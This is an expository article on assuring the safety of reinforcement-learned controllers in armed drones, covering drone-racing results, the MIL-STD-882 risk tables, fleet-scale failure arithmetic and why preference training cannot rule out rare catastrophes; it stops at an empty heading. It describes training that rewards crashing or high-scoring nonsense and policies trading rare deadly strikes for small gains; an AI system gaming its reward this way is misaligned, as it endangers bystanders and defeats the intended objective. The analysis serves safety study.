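# Assuring the safety of reinforcement-learned controllers in armed drones and other systems where one failure is catastrophic

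## How learned controllers are used in armed drones

An armed drone is an uncrewed aircraft that carries a weapon or is itself a weapon that explodes on arrival. Most fly on hand-written software while a person steers over a radio link. Some leave part of the work to a learned controller, which is software that chooses actions using a trained neural network instead of hand-written rules. A neural network is a large formula with many adjustable numbers, and training adjusts them until the output is good by some measure. Nobody specifies what the trained network will do in each situation, and it is hard to work this out from the numbers. If the drone carries explosives, one bad action can kill people. Anyone who builds, buys or fields such a drone therefore needs assurance, meaning evidence and argument that justify confidence that a system will be safe in a stated use.

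Armed drones are already numerous. The Straits Times article *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026) includes an estimate that drones of all kinds cause about 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine. Most of these drones are presumably steered by people. The article also reports that on 30 September 2026 the Pentagon announced a new military command for autonomous and robotic systems.

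### A drone that learns to hover

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as possible. For example, a drone that can only move up and down might be trained to stay two metres above the floor. Ten times a second its computer reads the *state*, which here is the height h and the vertical speed v. It then chooses an *action*, which is how hard to run the motors. After each action the training program gives a *reward*, a score such as −|h − 2|, which is zero at exactly two metres and −1 when the drone is a metre too high or too low. The *policy* is the trained rule that turns what the system senses into an action. At first the numbers that define the policy are random, and the drone hits the ceiling or drops. After each batch of flights the training algorithm adjusts these numbers so that actions followed by more reward than usual become more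 likely and the others less likely. Eventually the drone hovers. It has learned from the rewards to ease off the motors just before reaching two metres, without an engineer writing that rule.

So a great deal depends on the score. Suppose the designer also subtracts 100 points for hitting the floor, and ends the flight there. A clumsy policy that wobbles an average of 0.75 metres from the target for a twenty-second flight collects 200 × −0.75 = −150. A policy that simply cuts the motors falls two metres in about 0.6 seconds, loses four or five points on the way down and 100 at the bottom, and ends near −105. Under this reward, crashing beats flying badly, and early training can push the policy towards it. A larger penalty mends this particular case. But any finite penalty is a price, and training will accept some crashes if they buy enough reward elsewhere. (Where nobody can write the reward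 down at all, developers can use preference training, which fits a reward to human comparisons of sampled behaviour. Hovering needs nothing of the kind.)

### Training in simulation

A policy crashes so often while learning that it has to be trained in simulation. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld et al., 2023) describes Swift, a racing quadcopter trained this way. The policy's state was an estimate of the drone's position and motion on the track, and its actions were total thrust and rotation rates, the same commands a human racing pilot gives. The reward combined progress towards the next gate with a bonus for keeping that gate in the camera's view, which improves the position estimate.

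A policy that flies well in a simulator can fly a real drone badly, a problem known as the simulation gap. Kaufmann and colleagues traced it mainly to differences between the real and modelled behaviour of motors and air, and to noise in the sensors' estimate of where the drone is. They flew the real drone round the real track under motion-capture cameras, measured both kinds of error, added them to the simulator and trained the policy further. This worked, but they note that the errors depend on the environment, the aircraft, the track and the sensors, so a correction measured in one hall can't be assumed to hold in another.

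*MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a different remedy. The team, at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft), varied the physical properties of the simulated drone, most of them by 40 or 50%, so that the policy had to cope with a range of drones that they hoped would include the real one. Simulated lap times then matched real lap times closely. Simulated crash rates, which matter more for judging safety, were a poorer guide to real ones, because the simulator did not properly model the errors in camera-based position estimates that caused some of the real crashes.

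The simulation gap is one case of distribution shift, a difference between the situations met in training or testing and those met in use. A change in lighting is another. Swift's vision software assumed that the track would look as it had during training, and Kaufmann and colleagues say the system can fail if it does not. The TU Delft policy caused a subtler shift through its own flying. Its violent turns, combined with the vibration of the frame, pushed the accelerometer past its limit of 16 g. The faulty readings made the position estimate drift, and the drone crashed several times before the team found the cause. The team then had the software fall back on a physical model whenever the sensor readings differed too much from the model's predictions. This fix worked in all three of the flights that followed, but it addressed a fault that the team had already seen.

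### Four functions in one aircraft

The phrase "AI drone" runs together four jobs, which different pieces of software do and which fail in different ways.

Flight control keeps the aircraft in the air and carries out its turns. Engineers usually write it by hand, as loops of code that compare the aircraft's attitude with the intended one and adjust the motors to correct the difference. Reinforcement learning has advanced furthest in this function. The TU Delft network, which has three layers of 64 artificial neurons, replaces the hand-written loops entirely and sends commands straight to the motors 500 times a second. Learned controllers have also flown the X-62A, a modified American fighter used as a test aircraft.

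Navigation software works out where the aircraft is and where it should go next. Its core is also mostly hand-written, though it often takes input from a trained image network. Both racing drones combined camera and motion-sensor readings in a Kalman filter, a standard formula for weighing noisy measurements against a prediction. A trained network detected the gates and passed their positions to the filter. In war, jamming disrupts navigation. UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, a Ukrainian news agency's survey of expert opinion, describes software that takes over when satellite signals or the operator's link drop out.

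Developers usually train target recognition on labelled images, in which someone has marked what is where. The network learns to reproduce the marks, without rewards or trial and error. The TU Delft team trained the gate recogniser on its unarmed drone in a similar way, using seven computer-made images for each real, hand-labelled one. The military analyst Oleksii Hetman told UNN that the computer on a weapon compares the camera's picture with examples loaded beforehand and steers towards the match, but does not "understand" the situation as an operator does.

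In most of the systems that their makers describe in public, a person decides whether to engage by picking the target before the software takes over. Where software makes the decision, it could follow a hand-written rule instead of a learned one, such as attacking if the recogniser detects a listed kind of object inside a set area. Public evidence is lacking that any fielded drone chooses its targets through a policy trained by reinforcement learning, and the racing results below should not be taken as such evidence.

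An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. The definition depends on whether a person performs those two functions, not on how the system was trained. A munition with a simple hand-written trigger can therefore qualify, while a drone with a reinforcement-learned flight controller does not if a person chooses each target. States have argued for more than a decade over whether autonomous weapons need their own treaty. The person who activates such a weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when or where, according to an overview of the treaty talks by Anews, a Turkish news outlet.

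### The racing evidence

The best public record of reinforcement-learned flight comes from racing, where the rules are fixed and crashes are counted. Swift flew 25 head-to-head races of three laps on a seven-gate track against three human champions, who had a week to practise beforehand. It won 15: five of nine against Alex Vanover, four of seven against Thomas Bitmatta and six of nine against Marvin Schaepper. Eight of its ten losses came from collisions, four with the opponent's drone and four with a gate, and only two from being slower. Kaufmann and colleagues partly explain the collisions by noting that a human pilot with a clear lead slows down to be safe, whereas Swift had no information about its opponent and flew for the fastest expected time whether or not it was ahead.

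Swift raced in a laboratory, on hardware its makers had prepared, as TU Delft pointed out when its team won in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. In Abu Dhabi, the organisers supplied the drone, which had a single camera, and laid out the track. They forbade modifications and any outside tracking system. The TU Delft drone set the best time, 16.56 seconds for two laps, and then beat three human world champions in a knockout. According to Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots* (2026), the drone posted faster times than the three champions. That is fair for the recorded times, but none of the three humans has a finishing time in the heat he flew against the drone, and the drone has none in the final either.

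Bahnam and colleagues trained several networks and found that the faster ones were less reliable. The network that won the time trial completed five of its seven flights. The most reliable network, whose best time was about six seconds slower, completed 38 of 43 flights (88.4%), and the team attributed most of its mishaps to hardware or development work. In a separate race among four autonomous drones, the TU Delft drone caught up with slower drones, which it had no means of detecting, and flew into one.

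Later results have favoured human pilots. *On Your Own* (2025), from the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi, reports a lap of 5.04 seconds for a human pilot and 5.60 for TII's drone. When the Abu Dhabi championship returned in January 2026, TII's drone set the fastest autonomous lap, at 12.032 seconds, according to ITWeb's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026). It then met the human champion, MinChan Kim, in a best-of-nine final. Dajani (2026), in *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*, reports that the score was four wins each when TII's drone clipped a gate in the last heat and could not recover. Kim's drone had also fallen during the contest, but he was able to fly on. In that day's race between four autonomous drones, two clipped gates almost at once, a third spiralled off course and one finished. Aaesha Al Shehhi,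 a researcher on the TII team, blamed unfamiliar lighting and the disturbed air behind other drones. She said her team trains for disturbances, but sometimes "you only discover the problems after the flight".

The best learned controllers are about as fast as the best human pilots. When they lose, it is mostly because they hit something.

### Why a weapon cannot borrow a racer's crash rate

Drone racing penalizes crashes only lightly, both in contest rules and in training rewards. Anduril, an American weapons maker, runs a contest called the AI Grand Prix, partly to recruit engineers. Brejlová reports in *Z tisíců týmů až mezi deset nejlepších* that each team in the semi-final had four identical drones and was out only after wrecking all of them. A team from Kazakhstan flew its drone into the frame of the first gate at full speed. The Czech team she interviewed flew slowly from gate to gate,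 still had two drones left, and came ninth of fifteen. Under such rules, a policy that sometimes crashes but usually wins is a good policy. In training, the TU Delft team gave all six of its networks the same modest crash penalty, and it raced the fastest of them against the humans.

When an armed drone fails, the loss can exceed the price of the aircraft. Military Times' *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition* (2026) reports that the Pentagon ordered 14,000 drones from a single maker, Neros, in the autumn of 2026. If a fleet of that size failed as often as the most reliable TU Delft network, which failed on five of 43 flights, about 1,600 drones would fail on their first flight. This figure illustrates scale and is not an estimate of how often Neros drones fail. Many failures in combat would waste a drone and hurt nobody, but a few could come down on people whom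 nobody meant to attack. Copies of one network also share its weaknesses, so a low sun that blinds one drone may blind every drone in the air that evening.

Crash rates also miss what may be the worst case, in which the flight controller works correctly but the drone flies into the wrong vehicle. Drone racing has no equivalent failure, because every gate on the track is a correct target. A weapon needs a tolerable error rate for each of its four functions, and racing results are evidence about only the first and, in part, the second.

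### What drones in the field do without a person

The strongest evidence of autonomy in fielded drones concerns the last stretch of an attack. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, a small Ukrainian attack drone whose onboard computer takes control for the final 500 metres. Dozens of Ukrainian units use it. To get past jamming, the drone continues towards the target the operator has found after the radio link fails near the ground. The Neros drone that the Pentagon ordered has a similar feature, which the company says flies it to an "operator-selected target". On these descriptions, a person still decides to engage and software steers the drone. Neither account attributes the steering to reinforcement learning. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs the company behind the Lupynis, told NPR that its AI relies on simple image-recognition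 tools and is very different from the kind that drives cars.

He also said that such software lets a drone navigate, choose a target, or fly towards one without a human. Only one of these three functions would make the drone an autonomous weapon system, and it is unclear from his statement which of them the units at the front are using.

The evidence for claims of fuller autonomy, several of which McAuliffe collects in *Lethal algorithms*, is weaker. Ukrainian analysts who took apart Russian V2U drones found a computer running AI software and, in versions from late 2025, no communications hardware. Without a radio, no operator could have intervened after launch. McAuliffe considers the V2U fully autonomous, and she may be right, but the missing radio is not evidence of how narrowly someone had set the target beforehand. She also reports that in July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians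 at a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, after operators had chosen the general area and software had chosen the final point of impact. Ukraine's former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov has said that a drone that selects its own targets took part in strikes in Crimea. McAuliffe doubts that the quadcopters Ukraine reportedly used near Bakhmut chose anything themselves, since other reports say they followed a preset programme. She estimates that a small percentage of the millions of drones launched by both sides have any such features, but adds that reliable numbers do not exist.

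The older and most cited case is from Libya. In March 2021 the UN Panel of Experts on Libya reported on fighting in 2020, in which forces allied to the Tripoli government had pursued the retreating troops of Khalifa Haftar. The weapons it listed included the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge. The panel called such munitions lethal autonomous weapons systems, programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, and summed up this capability as "fire, forget and find". The passage describes what the munition could do but does not identify anyone killed by a Kargu-2 acting on its own, although many newspapers presented it as an account of the first killing by an autonomous weapon. The manufacturer, STM, has said that the drone attacks only when an operator gives the command.

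Public information does not always establish how far a person was involved in a particular attack, as Anews observes. From outside, a strike on a gas station looks the same whether an operator chose it, a recogniser mistook it for something else, or the navigation was off by a street. The parties are not neutral either, since a company selling drones has a reason to emphasise their autonomy, and an army facing questions about dead civilians may have a reason to downplay it or to blame the software. The munition's log and the operator's orders would settle such a case, but armies seldom publish either.

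## Which failures must be excluded, and how rarely they may happen

Engineers cannot design or test a drone against the requirement that it never kill a civilian by mistake, so safety engineers break the requirement into parts. They list what could go wrong, grade each failure by the harm it could do, and set a maximum rate for it. The list and grades for a learned controller are much the same as for any other machine, but the rates are harder to set, partly because copies of one network can all fail at once.

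### The American military standard

American weapons programmes follow MIL-STD-882, the Pentagon's standard for system safety. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), lists edition E with Change 1, dated 27 September 2023, as the current version. The Department of the Air Force (2026) still cited edition E in a May 2026 supplement. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that a Pentagon working group had found 62 gaps in the standard, and that an edition F would follow if the Pentagon's standards council agreed.

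The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (edition E, as first issued in 2012) separates a *hazard*, a condition that could lead to harm, from a *mishap*, the harmful event itself. If low sun makes a recogniser label a bus as an army truck, the wrong label is the hazard and a strike on the bus is the mishap. The worst of the four severity classes, Catastrophic, covers any mishap that could cause a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of $10 million or more. The mildest, Negligible, covers losses under $100,000 and injuries that cause no lost workday. A small drone crashing in an empty field is a Negligible mishap, but the same fault above a busy street could cause a Catastrophic one.

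Each hazard also gets a probability level, and the two grades together give a risk level. The table uses the example probabilities from an appendix to the standard. The table's third column shows these probabilities multiplied by 20,000 attacks.

| Probability level | Chance per attack | Expected mishaps in 20,000 attacks | Risk level if Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 1 in 10 or more | 2,000 or more | High |
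| Probable | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 200 to 2,000 | High |
| Occasional | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 20 to 200 | High |
| Remote | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 0.02 to 20 | Serious |
| Improbable | under 1 in 1,000,000 | under 0.02 | Medium |

A catastrophic hazard is never rated Low, however rare it is. Designers can remove it from the table only by eliminating it, and the standard does not count training or warnings as elimination. But the standard does not prohibit any of these risk levels. An official with the right authority may accept even a High risk, provided that a representative of the users formally agrees. The label "Remote" is also broad enough to cover both a fleet that will probably never have a disaster and one where twenty are expected.

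Civil aviation has a firmer limit. For large airliners, American and European regulators expect each failure condition that could destroy the aircraft to occur no more than about once per billion flight hours. They derived this figure from past accident rates. Airliners used to have roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, and about a tenth of these came from faults in the aircraft's own systems, or one per ten million hours. The regulators then assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions and divided that rate equally among them.

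Military figures are given per attack and civil figures per flight hour, so they must be converted to the same unit before they can be compared. If an attack flight lasts twenty minutes, one disaster per million attacks equals three per million flight hours, which is 3,000 times the airliner limit. Some of that gap is justified because an airliner carries hundreds of people.

### What the standard requires of software

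Failure rates work well for parts that wear out, but software does not wear out. The standard states that the failure probability of a single software function is "difficult at best" to determine and cannot come from historical data, so it grades software by how much control it has. The top category, Autonomous, covers software that controls potentially dangerous hardware when nothing else could detect a fault and safely intervene. If such software could cause a catastrophic mishap, the programme must analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. If the programme skips any of this work, it must record the risk as High.

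These categories don't distinguish between software rules written by people and those produced by training, but the code analysis is much less useful for a learned controller. A trained network's code is mostly a short routine for multiplying and adding numbers. An inspector could find no flaws in it and still not know what the drone will do, because the drone's behaviour depends on the numbers learned in training.

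The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) supplements the standard with guidance on autonomy and AI. The problems it lists include the consequences of self-learning systems and the possibility that an AI system causes unintended harm to complete its mission. Its precepts are recommendations, and a programme may depart from one if it records an engineering reason and the appropriate authority accepts the added risk.

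### The hazards of an armed drone

A weapon is supposed to do harm, so its designers must say which harm counts as a failure. UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from the UN's disarmament research institute, defines an accident with an autonomous weapon as harm to people whom nobody intended to harm, or harm at an unintended time or place. For an armed drone, at least five kinds of event belong on the list:

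- The drone strikes civilians, because the recogniser mislabels them, the navigation is off, or they walk into the area after the attack has begun.
- It strikes its own side, for example because both armies drive the same model of truck.
- It leaves the permitted area while its position estimate drifts.
- It attacks after an abort order, which arrived too late or not at all.
- It starts a clash that neither government wanted, perhaps by crossing a border or by setting off the other side's automatic defences.

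A longer list of failures would include a drone returning to base with a live warhead and an operator being unable to tell what state the drone is in.

All five failures can kill, so they are all Catastrophic, the standard's highest class. One mistaken death is therefore in the same class as the start of a war. A programme that wants a stricter limit for failures that could start a war has to write its own version of the tables and get it approved.

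The 2012 text barely addressed harm to civilians as a separate matter. According to DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)*, Change 1 added a definition of civilian harm that covers deaths and injuries, damage to civilian objects and, as far as practicable, harm to the services on which civilian life depends. Programmes must now identify requirements for limiting such harm, write them into the specification and pass them on to subcontractors, but Change 1 sets no acceptable rate for it. The stated purpose of the Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is to "minimize the probability and consequences" of failures, which also sets no rate.

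### The point of no recall

Many errors in an attack do no harm if someone catches them in time. For example, an operator may notice that the software has marked a tractor as a target and pick another. After some point, errors can no longer be corrected, and every one that remains will take effect. An engineer needs to know when that point comes, because every check has to happen before it.

The operator's last chance to call off an attack often comes well before the explosion. The Ukrainian Lupynis drone steers itself over its last 500 metres, which take 18 seconds at an assumed speed of 100 km/h. If the radio link fails at the start of that stretch, the operator can no longer call off the attack in the 18 seconds before impact. The onboard software could still turn the drone away until perhaps the last second or two, but only if it can detect that something is wrong. For a drone without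 a radio, the operator's last chance is at launch.

This loss can be graded using an appendix to the standard, which rates a software defect by how many independent safeguards remain to prevent it from causing a catastrophic or critical mishap. Human actions count as safeguards. The risk is Low with three safeguards left, Medium with two, Serious with one and High with none. If the operator is one of two safeguards on a drone, the risk rises from Medium to Serious when the link drops, even though the software has not changed.

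### When stopping is not safe

A factory robot usually becomes safe when someone cuts its power, but a drone that cuts its motors falls, with its explosives, on whatever is below. Circling until the battery runs out only postpones the fall. The designer has to choose in advance among several imperfect ways to end the flight, and the best choice over open fields may be the worst over a town.

Missile defence is harder still, because failing to fire can also kill people. If a ship's defences shut down whenever their software's assessment is uncertain, a missile may get through and sink the ship. But if they fire in those cases, they may hit an airliner or a friendly aircraft, as American Patriot batteries hit friendly aircraft in 2003. Limiting wrongful shots is not enough, because a system that never fires would meet that limit. The requirement must also limit missed threats, and for a given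 sensor and decision time, tightening one limit usually means loosening the other.

An attack drone chasing a truck rarely faces this dilemma. If it breaks off, the truck may escape, which can lead to deaths later, but there is usually time for another attempt. A strict rule of holding back when in doubt is therefore easier to justify for attack drones than for missile defences.

### The arithmetic of a fleet

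Even if each attack is very unlikely to end in disaster, a fleet that makes many attacks can be likely to cause at least one. If each attack independently has a probability p of ending in disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in n attacks is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 in 10,000, the expected number of disasters in 20,000 attacks is two, and the chance of at least one is 86%. If p is 1 in 1,000,000, that chance falls to about 2%. To keep it below 1%, p would have to be about 1 in 2,000,000.

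Whether a failure rate is acceptable depends on how often the weapon will be used, so under the standard's appendix programmes should define the size of the fleet. In the war in Ukraine, both sides have launched millions of drones. In two million attacks, even a failure rate of 1 in 1,000,000 would again mean two expected disasters and an 86% chance of at least one.

### When every copy fails together

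The formula assumes that drones fail independently of each other. That is roughly true of failures caused by a cracked propeller, but not of those caused by a weakness in a network that every drone carries. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault makes many copies of a system fail under the same condition.

Suppose an army flies those 20,000 attacks as twenty evenings of 1,000 drones each, still with an average error rate of 1 in 10,000. If the errors are independent, about one evening in 200 has two or more disasters. Suppose instead that all the errors come from one rare condition, such as a particular haze at sunset, which occurs on one evening in 10,000 and causes every drone in the air to err. The expected number of disasters over the twenty evenings is still two, but the chance of having any falls from 86% to 0.2%. If the condition does occur, 1,000 drones strike the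 wrong thing within the same hour.

Real fleets presumably fall somewhere between these extremes, since the drones see different scenes from different angles. The average rate doesn't show which extreme a fleet is closer to, and for some hazards this matters a great deal. A government can apologise for one drone that strays over a border, but a thousand crossing at once would look like an invasion. A clean record is also weak evidence against a shared fault, because nineteen evenings without a failure may only mean that there has been no haze yet.

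An enemy makes failure rates harder to estimate. Haze occurs by chance, but an enemy who discovers what misleads the network can reproduce those conditions repeatedly. UNIDIR lists spoofing, jamming and "behavioural hacking" among the possible causes of failure, and engineers cannot look up a natural frequency for any of them.

Shared faults also make the usual remedy, adding a backup, less effective. Two independent recognisers that each err once in 10,000 attacks will both err in the same attack once in 100 million. If a tenth of each recogniser's errors come from a shared cause, both will fail together about once in 100,000 attacks, a thousand times more often. A backup that is a copy of the same network, given the same image, adds almost no protection.

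### Whether such accidents can be designed out

Some theorists doubt that any list of hazards can be complete. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, the parts affect one another in ways the operators cannot see, so it is unclear what has gone wrong. In a tightly coupled system, there is no slack between the parts, so a failure can spread before anyone understands it. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the operators disbelieved some correct instrument readings because the readings did not fit their idea of how the plant could behave.

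UNIDIR applies the argument to autonomous weapons, and expects many of them to be complex and tightly coupled or to work inside larger systems that are. It also disputes that safeguards always help, because a backup adds parts that can interact in unforeseen ways, and people may take more risks because they trust it. This seems to conflict with the American standard, which lowers the risk level for each independent safeguard, but both can be right if the safeguard is simple and really independent.

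The argument seems weaker for a single small drone, which has few parts to interact, than for large numbers of automatic weapons on two sides. UNIDIR cites a 2016 talk by the defence analyst Paul Scharre on "flash war", which compares such a conflict to stock-market flash crashes, in which trading programs react to one another faster than people can step in. Each side's weapons might work as designed and still start a battle. Neither side could find this hazard by testing its own weapons, because it depends on how they interact with the enemy's.

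The main reply to Perrow's theory that accidents in complex systems are inevitable comes from researchers on "high reliability", who study organisations that run dangerous technology with very few accidents. They point to aircraft carriers, air traffic control centres and nuclear power stations, where staff constantly train and worry about failure, and learn from small errors. Scheduled airlines also fly complex aircraft, yet they now have about one fatal accident in several million flights. Perrow's theory gives no accident rate, so "inevitable" could mean once a month or once a century, and the airlines' record shows that accidents in a complex system can be very rare.

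UNIDIR answers that armies have priorities besides safety. Commanders may order radio silence to keep an attack secret, even though the operator then can't stop a drone that misbehaves. They may also not want their weapons to be too predictable, since the enemy could exploit that. Learning from accidents also requires honest records, which armies seldom publish.

UNIDIR's argument is stronger here. The airlines reached their rate over decades, with designs that change slowly, public investigations and almost nobody trying to make the aircraft crash. A drone maker in wartime has none of these advantages. It can aim for the same rate, but it would be rash to assume that aviation's methods will achieve it. It is safer to assume that some accident will happen and to limit its size, for instance by capping how many drones with the same software are in the air at once.

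## Why training on sampled preferences cannot exclude a rare disaster

Preference training, also known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), learns a reward from human comparisons. Developers use it when people can recognise good behaviour but can't write a formula for it. For example, most people could pick the calmer of two flights past a crowd, but few could express calmness in terms of speed, distance and angle.

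The same method can be applied to safety by having people mark dangerous flights as worse. This can make dangerous behaviour less common, but for several separate reasons it cannot show that a drone will stay below a limit such as one disaster in a million attacks.

### From comparisons to a policy

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes the version of the method that most later work follows, and tests it on Atari video games and simulated robots. A policy acts in the simulator, and the program cuts the recording into clips one or two seconds long. A person watches two clips and picks the better one, calls them equal, or says they can't be compared, in which case the program drops the pair. The contractors who compared the clips took three to five seconds per pair.

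The program then trains a *reward model*, a second neural network that gives a number to what the machine sensed and did at each moment. The sum of these numbers over a clip is the clip's score, r. The Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, turns the scores of clips A and B into the probability that a person prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

The gap between two players' chess ratings similarly predicts who will win. If two clips have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring clip's chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

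Finally, ordinary reinforcement learning trains the policy, with the reward model's numbers in place of a hand-written reward. For language models, developers usually subtract a penalty for straying from the starting policy. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) gives the standard objective, which in simplified notation is:

J = average of r − β × KL(policy, starting policy)

The average covers the situations in training and the policy's responses to them. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's choices differ from those of the starting policy, and β sets the weight of the penalty for that difference. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates what people want, and it is least reliable for behaviour unlike anything they have judged. Without the penalty, language models often learn to produce nonsense that scores well, according to *Open Problems and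 Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023).

The steps repeat, with people judging new clips as the policy improves. The method needs little human effort. Christiano and colleagues collected feedback on less than 1% of what the policy did, and about an hour of a person's time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip.

### Where developers use it

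Early applications were often control problems like these, but the method became famous through ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it as one stage in training modern language models, which mainly shapes style and other preferences that are hard to quantify. Many such systems now use it by default, according to *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025).

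Little published work applies preference training to drones. The clearest example is *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (Merk, Geles and colleagues, 2025). One person compared 1,064 pairs of simulated clips and gave a usable answer for 1,000 of them. The whole process, including training, took four hours and 43 minutes. The policy then flew continuous vertical loops on a real 220-gram quadcopter without further training. The annotator had earlier hand-written a reward function for the same manoeuvre, but their choices between clips agreed with it only 60.7% of the time. This is a good argument for preference training, because even an expert's formula was a poor guide to what the expert wanted.

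In *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour*, Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023) trained a simulated fast jet to follow another aircraft, chase it and approach a runway. Judgements from real pilots would have been expensive, so a program with a hidden scoring formula made the comparisons. The reward model was a tree of readable rules, and it performed about as well as a neural network.

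Other projects use looser forms of human feedback. For *HALO* (2025), people answered yes-or-no questions about the view from a robot's camera, such as whether the robot could turn left, and their answers shaped a reward for navigation. In *Towards Precise Intent-Aligned VLA Aerial Navigation via Expert-Guided GRPO* (2026), a language model scored whole drone flights against written instructions, and the researchers compared its scores with pilots' scores for 10,000 flights. None of these projects involved a weapon or the choice of a target.

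### What the sample leaves out

Suppose that a scene, such as a bus parked among army trucks in low sun, comes up once in a million flights. The chance that it is absent from 100,000 independent flights is 0.999999^100,000, or about 90%. If it is absent, nobody compares ways of handling it, and training does nothing to correct the policy's behaviour in it. But an army that launches two million attacks under the same conditions will probably meet the scene at least once.

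People judge far less flight than the policy flies in training. The annotator in the quadcopter experiment judged 2,000 clips of 1.25 seconds, or about 42 minutes of flight. The policy trained for 30 million steps, which is about 167 hours if the simulator ran at the real drone's rate of 50 commands a second. An event that occurs in one clip in 1,000 has a 14% chance of appearing in none of the 2,000 clips. For an event that occurs in one clip in a million, the chance is 99.8%.

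Successful training makes the problem worse, because a policy that has learned to avoid crashes produces few crashes for people to judge. Casper and colleagues describe a related problem. If the reward model scores some behaviour too low, the policy stops producing it, so the behaviour no longer appears in the clips people judge and nobody corrects the score.

Developers can train several reward models at once and ask people to compare the pairs of clips on which the models disagree, as Christiano's team and Merk's both did. This can direct people's attention to unclear cases, although Christiano and colleagues found that it made results worse on some tasks. It can select only from clips that the policy has already produced, and models trained on the same comparisons can agree and still be wrong.

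A drone may still behave safely in a scene that was missing from training, because networks often extend what they have learned sensibly to new cases. A policy that keeps clear of cars, for example, will probably keep clear of vans. But as Casper and colleagues point out, many different reward models can fit the same comparisons, even with unlimited data, and they may disagree about the cases that nobody judged. An inspector can read the trees that Bewley and colleagues used as reward models and, if no rule mentions altitude, can see that the model will not penalise flying too low. A neural reward model gives every scene a score, but the score doesn't show whether any comparison supports it.

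### How much worse is a disaster?

Suppose the bus does appear in the sample, the drone hits it, and people mark that clip as worse. The reward model still has to learn how much worse, and comparisons are poor evidence of that.

The Bradley-Terry formula infers the gap in reward between two clips from how often people disagree or change their minds about which is better. If they prefer a smooth flight to a jerky one 95% of the time, the gap is about three points. If they always prefer the jerky flight to one that hits a bus, almost any large gap fits. A gap of 10 points predicts that choice 99.995% of the time, and a gap of 1,000 predicts it practically every time. People would give the same answers if the worse clip showed the start of a war. The number of people killed therefore has almost no influence on the gap the model learns, which depends on how long it trains and on what its developers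 do to keep the numbers small.

Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because they sometimes make mistakes even on easy pairs. This assumption is sensible, but it means the model never predicts more than 95% agreement, so widening the reward gap within a pair beyond about five points hardly improves the fit.

The size of the gap matters because the policy maximises an average. Suppose the penalty for striking the bus is 10 points and the scene comes up once in a million flights. The strike then lowers the average by 0.00001 points per flight. If flying slightly faster gains 0.001 points per flight but makes the drone hit the bus whenever the scene occurs, the gain is a hundred times the loss, and training favours the faster policy. The penalty would have to exceed 1,000 points to reverse this, or a million points if flying faster gained a whole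 point per flight.

An average can account for a rare disaster correctly, but only if the loss has the right size and the scene occurs often enough in training to count. Ordinary preference training secures neither condition. (Constrained and risk-averse training replace the plain average with a stricter aim, though they too need some measure of the harm.)

The penalty for straying from the starting policy offers little protection, because it is also an average. Any difference in behavior in a one-in-a-million scene is multiplied by one millionth, however large it is. The penalty also helps only if the starting policy is safe in that scene, and a randomly initialized drone policy is not safe.

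If the clips do not show which flights will end badly, people's comparisons may not reflect rare losses at all. Casper and colleagues say that comparisons then favour policies with a high median result instead of a high average. In their example, option A is always worth 1, while people judge option B to be worth 10 in 40% of cases and 0 in the rest. B is worth 4 on average, yet A wins 60% of the comparisons. With a weapon, comparisons could instead favour the riskier policy. A policy that looks slightly better in 9,999 flights out of 10,000 and kills a bystander in the other would win almost every comparison.

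Comparisons also set no minimum standard. If both clips show a drone skimming over a crowd, one is still preferred. Adding 1,000 points to every clip's score leaves all the differences unchanged, so the formula works equally well for a set of safe flights and a set of dangerous ones. Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2025), in *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, make a similar objection to the training of language models, arguing that asking which of two answers is less harmful tolerates harm, because both may be harmful.

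Developers could ask people for numerical ratings, which carry more information than choices, but Casper and colleagues warn that people find ratings harder to give and calibrate them poorly. In theory, people could compare gambles, such as a slow, safe flight against a faster one with a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone. Their answers would reveal how bad they think a death would be. But a two-second clip does not show a probability, and most people have little intuition for the difference between one in a million and one in 100,000.

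### What people cannot see in a clip

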